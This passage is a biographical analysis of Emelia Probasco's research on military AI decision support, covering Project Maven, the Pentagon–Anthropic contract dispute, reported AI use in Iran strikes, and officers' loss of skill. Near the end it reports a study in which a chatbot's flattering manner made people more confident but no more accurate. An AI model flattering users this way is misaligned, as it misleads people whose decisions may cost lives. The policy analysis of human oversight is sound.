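The paper recommends standards for who is qualified to use a system, designs that stay consistent through upgrades, and regular reviews of the rules for use. Probasco had raised the first point in her 2022 paper.

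### Conditions for use

In April 2025 Probasco, Helen Toner, Matthew Burtell and Tim Rudner applied these ideas to software like Maven. They also wrote a conference paper, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, partly because developers had begun advertising systems that would both analyse battlefield data and act on it.

CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* acknowledges that AI software could help commanders who must combine a lot of information quickly when lives are at stake. It discusses the software's limits at greater length, under three headings.

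The first is scope. AI tends to fail in settings that differ from its training. For example, software trained on pictures of Europe in winter may fail to find tanks in a desert. AI can also predict things that follow physical laws, such as the path of a shell, much better than it can predict an enemy general's decisions, which remain uncertain no matter how much computing power is used.

Data are also a problem, because wars are rare enough to leave few examples to learn from, and enemies hide things and plant false evidence. Where examples are scarce, a human analyst who understands the context may do better than an AI system.

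The last heading is how people and machines work together. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can state false things confidently and invent reasons for them. A tired officer may accept these claims, especially if they agree with what he already believes. An organisation can make this worse by cutting staff or time because the software seems capable.

The four authors therefore propose that commanders specify when and where their units may use a system. Operators would need training, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam. Units would need regular certification, much as they do for other dangerous work. Each unit would have a "Responsible AI Officer," modelled on existing safety officers, who would record errors and harm and report them up the chain of command.

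These are sensible proposals, but it isn't clear what would make a busy commander adopt them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets or courses of action. If they are right, a unit could ignore all the proposed conditions without violating the directive, which Probasco had described in 2024 as the most important of the policies guiding responsible military AI.

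### Ammunition and air strikes

In *Beyond Targeting*, published in July 2026, Probasco and Igor Mikolic-Torreira looked at whether this kind of software might also help supply ammunition to artillery units and plan air strikes.

When artillery units find targets faster, they use up their shells sooner. To resupply them, planners need to know what each unit has left, what it will probably fire next, which trucks and drivers are free and which roads are safe. They now piece this together from calls, emails and status reports with a reputation for being incomplete and wrong. Maven already holds the list of targets, and with the other data it could keep a draft ammunition order up to date and plan deliveries much as FedEx or Amazon does.

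Air strikes are harder to plan. Staff have to match each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew, tankers for refuelling and radio frequencies, and the standard cycle takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira was presumably the author who saw how much the delay frustrated General Tommy Franks in Iraq in 2003, since Probasco was then at Oxford. Staff still do much of the work in Excel and PowerPoint. If someone moves a building to the no-strike list and a planner elsewhere has an old copy, the planner could target the building and kill civilians.

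The authors would leave the choice of weapons and detailed mission planning to experienced people, and have software do the scheduling and write the daily orders. They estimate that scheduling, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, might take a few hours with tools that do not exist yet. They also hope for gains on the scale of "20 do the work of 2,000," but little published evidence supports that comparison.

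Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the software is the easier part, since delivery companies already use something similar. The main obstacle is data about America's own forces, which are often kept in a squadron's files or a depot's spreadsheet. A scheduling program might find two aircraft and two pilots for a mission but have no data on whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile. Units hesitate to share such records because others might misread them or find errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call this problem primarily bureaucratic and are optimistic about it, because in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to share data. But they also note that a Pentagon review called for common data standards twenty years earlier, and that there has been little progress since on information about things like trucks and pilots' qualifications.

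The paper also lists risks, including automation bias, less checking of information and pressure to cut the number of people involved. There are still no good tools for warning operators that an AI system is probably wrong. Probasco expanded on a related concern, the loss of skills, in a Foreign Affairs article that August.

### Working with allies

Sharing information is even harder between countries. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, which Probasco wrote with Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn in September 2026, considers four uses for decision-support software among allies: a common map of the battlefield, joint targeting, translation, and deciding which secrets one country may show another. Software could help with disclosure decisions by checking documents against the rules, which is slow work for people. It could also track the limits each government puts on its forces, which staff now keep in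 "enormous spreadsheets."

Here too, the authors found that the main obstacles were political or bureaucratic. Governments restrict what they share, follow different security standards and do not fully trust each other or the technology. Some allies face criticism at home for buying from Palantir. The US government's actions against Anthropic have added to doubts about American suppliers, and several countries now want their own AI, which could make it harder to connect their systems.

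Security approval can take 18 months on American networks, but NATO's version of Maven got initial approval in six months and full approval in a year. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* describes a platform that can run different AI models, including those of the French company Mistral. That should ease the worry about depending on one American AI company, though not about depending on Palantir. In an August article for an Australian think tank, the three authors had urged Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand to learn from NATO's example.

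### Maven becomes permanent

In 2024 Probasco called Maven's long-term prospects unclear. The corps' version ran mostly on temporary, experimental funding, which start-ups in particular could not rely on. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, wrote that Maven would become a program of record, with its own continuing budget line and managing office. CSIS reports that the memo gave oversight to the Chief Digital and AI Office within 30 days, and that the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management system in its 2027 budget. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, describes the renaming of that office to the Super Intelligence Office (SIO).

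The decision gives the project much of the long-term commitment Probasco had asked for, but it could also slow it. Contractors had told her they liked working without the usual programme office, and the 90-day cycles depended on changing direction and suppliers easily. A large permanent budget built around Palantir's platform may make both harder.

Maven had already spread well beyond artillery. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon now also uses it for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a report on the department's AI chief. *Beyond Targeting*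 recommended this kind of expansion, but user numbers don't measure whether Maven has improved the military's decisions.

### China's requests

Probasco's research also covered the Chinese military's plans for AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026) studied the military's procurement requests, which list what it wants to buy from suppliers. These requests are useful because they come from the buyers and describe specific needs, whereas speeches and journal articles may describe only ambitions. But a request does not prove that a supplier delivered a working product, and China is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive projects. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are similarly cautious, describing China as experimenting with decision support while Ukraine and Israel have already adopted it.

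## Public commentary and advice, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, Probasco's subject became front-page news, and she explained it to a much wider audience than policy papers reach. Her CSET staff page lists nine interviews and press comments on the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. She also discussed AI in warfare on Channel 4's podcast The Fourcast, and SXSW London, a technology and culture festival, listed her as a speaker.

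### A drone over My Lai

On 16 March 1968 American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley attacked the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Their intelligence was wrong, and they found civilians instead of the enemy. They killed between 175 and 500 of them. More would have died if a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, had not landed several times to help the villagers. He argued with Calley, then went to get people out of a bunker and told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers.

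In *Military AI*, Probasco and the Georgetown philosopher Minji Jang (2025) asked whether a drone could ever do what Thompson did. No such drone existed in 2025, but infantry units were already training with drones, and companies were advertising software that could supposedly tell unarmed civilians from combatants.

Their answer depends on how far the machine may weigh one goal against another, and on how free people are to ignore it. An ordinary alarm clock is a tool, even though it stops its owner from sleeping. A clock that advised its owner to find a job with a later start would be more like a coach. At My Lai, the possibilities would look roughly like this:

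| What the drone does | What Calley can do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Films the village or relays radio messages | Use it or ignore it | Tool |
| Tells him the people below look like civilians and advises him to hold fire | Ignore it | Coach |
| Also reports him to headquarters if he carries on | Ignore it and face the consequences | A stricter coach |
| Threatens to shoot unless his soldiers stop | Obey | Enforcer |

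These roles differ by degree. A loud or emotionally manipulative voice puts more pressure on a frightened soldier than a text message does, even if the soldier may ignore both. Probasco and Jang count the newer decision support systems for commanders as coaches, so part of their scheme already applies to software in use. They do not recommend enforcers, and they want commanders to notice which role they are choosing. They suspect that Russian or Chinese leaders who distrust their junior officers may find the stricter roles tempting.

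The best reply is that a drone working from the same false report that led Calley's unit to attack might label the villagers as enemies. Soldiers could then take its silence as permission, which is a form of automation bias. If the drone instead mistook enemies for civilians, it would threaten troops who were defending themselves. Probasco and Jang accept that nobody knows whether enforcement would reduce civilian deaths.

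A drone that only reports refusals looks more promising, because it cannot shoot anyone by mistake. But the Army tried to cover up My Lai, so its reports would have to reach someone with no reason to suppress them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Nine months later, the question of who sets the limits on military AI came up in a contract negotiation. Anthropic had offered its chatbot, Claude, on a secure Palantir platform since late 2024, and Claude was the only large language model on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth called on AI companies to remove restrictions on their technology. According to Frenkel and Barnes (2026), in *Defense Dept. and Anthropic Square Off in Dispute Over A.I. Safety*, this led Anthropic to renegotiate. The two sides wanted different terms:

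- The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything lawful, without asking the company about each case.
- Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons with no human in the loop.

Things got worse after American forces, reportedly with some help from Claude, captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid on 3 January. According to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, the Pentagon was alarmed when an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about the raid. Anthropic disputed that the question was meant as disapproval. In mid-February officials threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which could force military contractors to stop using Claude in sensitive work. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) notes that the government usually reserves such penalties for foreign adversaries.

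Probasco wanted both sides to keep talking. She told The New York Times that people in the military were using Claude for good purposes and that "ripping this out of their hands" would do them a disservice. In *Can the Military Prevent AI From Going Full Terminator?* (2026), a New York Magazine interview, she said that Anthropic's worries about the technology's limits were realistic and that the contract terms were "pretty close".

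She did see one narrow but important gap between "all lawful use" and "no autonomous weapons", according to an excerpt from the interview in Briefly. The two phrases would mean nearly the same thing if American law banned autonomous weapons, but it doesn't. Pentagon policy requires human judgment, and the law only obliges the Pentagon to notify Congress if that policy changes. So the Pentagon could loosen its policy, notify Congress and lawfully put Claude in an autonomous weapon, but a ban in the contract would still apply.

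Probasco also saw problems with Anthropic's wording. She doubted that anyone could easily define "autonomous weapon" in a contract. Aegis, which the Navy has had for decades, might count as one in its most automatic mode. She made a similar point about "illegal surveillance of Americans", which sounds simple but keeps "whole armies of lawyers" busy.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Tuesday 24 February. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a deadline of 5:01 p.m. that Friday, and the talks failed that day. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) calls this designation rare for an American firm.

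### How close were they?

Later events partly support Probasco. Late that Friday, OpenAI announced its own deal for the classified network. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), OpenAI said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. If the Pentagon accepted those terms, its differences with Anthropic were probably small. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, concluded that the fight was about personalities and politics. GZERO Media (2026) reports a similar view from Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven and thought all sides were partly performing. Anthropic had even applied to use its models in voice-controlled drone swarms.

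The two sides had a concrete disagreement about surveillance, though. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* reports that the deal fell apart because the Pentagon still wanted to analyse bulk data on Americans, which could include their search histories, movements and card payments. Probasco gave her interview just before the deal collapsed, so she may not have known this. Her "pretty close" was more accurate about weapons than about surveillance.

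The Pentagon also had a reasonable case. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* compares Anthropic to a fighter jet maker that may warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G force but does not ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison works for autonomous weapons, where part of Anthropic's objection was that Claude is not reliable enough. It works less well for surveillance, because software that reads everyone's messages is no less of a threat to privacy when it is accurate.

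Anthropic sued the Pentagon on 9 March, according to CNAS's *Anthropic-Pentagon Clash Spotlights the Role of AI in War* (2026). It is unclear how far the case has progressed. The Pentagon has stopped depending on a single supplier. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to provide advanced AI on its most secret networks from one to eight. In 2024, Probasco had recommended alternatives to SpaceX for much the same reason, to avoid relying on one company.

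The political scientist Henry Farrell had predicted in March that the affair would make technology firms warier of defence work and allies warier of American technology. Judging by the new suppliers, he seems to have been wrong about the firms, or at least about companies of that kind. Probasco's September research on coalitions gave some support to his prediction about allies.

### AI in the Iran war

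The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the talks failed. The American military reportedly used Claude in the strikes (WBUR, 2026). This fits Probasco's warning that people were relying on the software and would find it hard to give up quickly.

Four days into the war she joined Horowitz, Farrell and Bryan Clark, a retired naval officer at the Hudson Institute, on the ChinaTalk podcast *EMERGENCY POD* (2026). She said it was easy to work out that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using Maven, and that Claude was part of Maven. But she did not know exactly what the command was doing with it. Much of what Maven does involves no AI, and she thought language models were most useful for dull work such as writing daily reports or removing secrets from intelligence before sharing it with an ally.

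She also thought newcomers to the debate underestimated the military's fail-safes. Engineers test a weapon, operators train on it, a superior authorises them to use it, and orders limit when they may switch it on and where they may point it. She added that weakening these checks would be a problem.

Clark replied that such checks suit weapons better than planning software. In his war games, players who run out of time eventually press what he called the "I believe" button and accept whatever plan the AI recommends. A carefully tested missile could then be fired at a target from a plan that nobody has checked.

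The war put great pressure on those checks. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. They also describe a Pentagon board, set up under a January 2026 strategy, that can waive testing and other requirements not in statute. Many of the fail-safes Probasco listed are military policy rather than law, so officials can remove them without asking Congress.

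One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to a Next Web report that month.

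These explanations point to different faults. An outdated record of a building's use would mislead a planner even without AI. Over-reliance on AI means that someone could have caught the error but didn't. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the Minab strike is not proof that AI caused the deaths. But if the strike was a mistake, as the reports suggest, the layers of protection Probasco had described either failed or were missing.

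Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco opened their July paper with a promise from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. At a conference in Italy that month, Probasco said that putting a human in the system does not automatically make it safe.

### With the Nobel laureates

The conference was the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, held from 14 to 16 July 2026 at the papal summer residence outside Rome. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that more than 200 people attended, including nuclear weapons researchers, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Pope Leo XIV had published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, two months earlier, and the participants used it as a common reference.

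Probasco spoke on the panel about the moral challenges of AI and war. ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026) lists the other speakers as the international relations scholar Toni Erskine, the diplomat Alexander Kmentt, the AI critic Gary Marcus, and Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines. Each speaker had eight minutes.

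The encyclical warns that AI makes war faster and more impersonal and reduces its victims to data. Probasco agreed that the risk was real, but said that armies had already done this without AI. Tired and frightened people already make lethal decisions, sometimes in what American troops call a BOGSAT, a "bunch of guys sitting around a table". She said a single AI advising such a group could mislead everyone by sounding objective. She proposed using ten or more AIs, each producing scenarios that challenge the group's assumptions.

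Ten models may not give ten independent opinions. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who depend on shared models lose the variety of thinking that would reveal what the models miss. If the ten models are similar, they could all make the same mistake, which would then look like a consensus. Someone would also have to read all those scenarios, probably under time pressure.

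She also objected to the phrase "machine speed", because a military decision has many parts. In her view, software that simply tells a soldier whether a strike is lawful would be "highly problematic", but software that finds the relevant evidence faster could leave the soldier just as much time to think about it. Commanders decide whether to use the time they save for thinking or for more strikes, and she wanted the assembly to press them to protect the time for thinking.

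In the introduction that CSET published with her remarks, she identified three themes from the conference. The first was worry about the growing danger of nuclear weapons, though some people wanted to abolish them and others to prevent their use. The second was worry about AI as a threat to humanity, especially in war. The third, closest to her own talk, was that AI might improve human decisions and so help prevent a nuclear war.

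The laureates ended by signing a Rome Declaration. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, new arms control talks, and safeguards on AI that improves itself without human help. Probasco thought the discussion it might prompt was worth more than the text, particularly if that discussion reached people far from Rome. She said governments distrust each other too much to talk easily, but engineers, officers and clergy can still exchange views. She also believed that many service members listen to religious leaders.

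Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network had a different emphasis, arguing that the declaration's practical value depends on governments and international organisations turning its principles into rules, and on developers making their systems transparent. He has the better argument on nuclear weapons, since discussion does not stop a rival from automating its launch system. Probasco's view suits her own field better, because training and professional habits can establish how long an officer should spend checking a target, which a treaty is unlikely to specify.

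### Losing the skill

A month later she wrote about what happens to those officers over a whole career. According to CSET's notice *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), her Foreign Affairs essay of 20 August examines how growing AI use affects military decision-making and human judgment, particularly as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training.

This danger develops more slowly than automation bias. Officers who have lost a skill, or never learned it, may check the machine carefully and still miss its errors.

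Staff officers learn to judge plans largely by making them. In 2025, an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base had the job of building courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to its commander (Richards and Arrington, 2026, *The Machine Staff*). If software does most of this work, a junior officer could reach high rank with little practice at it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat draw on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, to argue similarly that commanders build intuition through practice and keep it through experience, and that AI can weaken it. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure any loss of skill.

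The experimental evidence comes mostly from people outside the armed forces. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found that people who use language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, a pattern the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's flattering manner made people more confident but no more accurate. Both findings are worrying for anyone who uses a chatbot to plan air strikes. But the studies measured how people behave while they have the software, and provide little evidence about what those people could still do without it.

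Aviation, where the 2009 Air France crash raised the same worry, is a closer comparison. But automation takes away practice that pilots would otherwise get every week at work, while staff officers rarely plan a real war and get most of their practice from exercises the military designs. The military can therefore protect its officers' skills more easily than an airline can protect its pilots' skills, if it chooses to. It will also find it harder to notice a decline, because the flaws in a war plan may not show until there is a war.

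Soldiers may also be more resistant to automation bias than civilians. On the ChinaTalk podcast, Horowitz described a draft study he wrote with Lauren Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin that compared Army cadets at West Point with members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were much less prone to the bias, which Horowitz credited to their training in warfighting and decision-making. This is the most relevant evidence on whether findings about civilians apply to soldiers, and it suggests that they apply only in part. It also supports Probasco's concern, since soldiers' resistance could weaken if AI takes over the exercises that produced it.

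She had argued in Italy that the remedy was to prepare people as seriously as the technology. Besides the training and certification she and her co-authors had proposed in 2025, this meant regular exercises, engineers working alongside units, and oversight that matched the gravity of the decision. A state unwilling to pay for this, she said, "has already delegated the decision to the machine". Exercises with the software switched off would be a useful addition, because they would show directly whether a staff could still do the work.

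It is not clear that the Pentagon is willing to pay. Kane and Chaudhry point out that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 required the department to deploy new models within a month, but provided no money to make sure they were reliable and assigned no office to do it. There may be more time than that deadline implies. The Carnegie Endowment questions whether the US military can transform itself with AI in the near future, and Horowitz has long thought that the military adopts AI too slowly. But planning software is already widespread, and a loss of judgment would matter most in planning.

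### Non-resident fellow

Around this time, Probasco moved from senior fellow to non-resident senior fellow at CSET. The center's team page still listed her as a senior fellow on 29 July 2026, and her own page there listed the new title by 6 October. Her work published between those dates included an article on Indo-Pacific allies on 27 August and the coalition report in September.

New York Magazine had described her in March as the leader of CSET's research team on AI and national security. In 2026 CSET advertised a research lead post that sounds much like that job, so it was probably looking for her successor. Her CSET page doesn't list a new employer.
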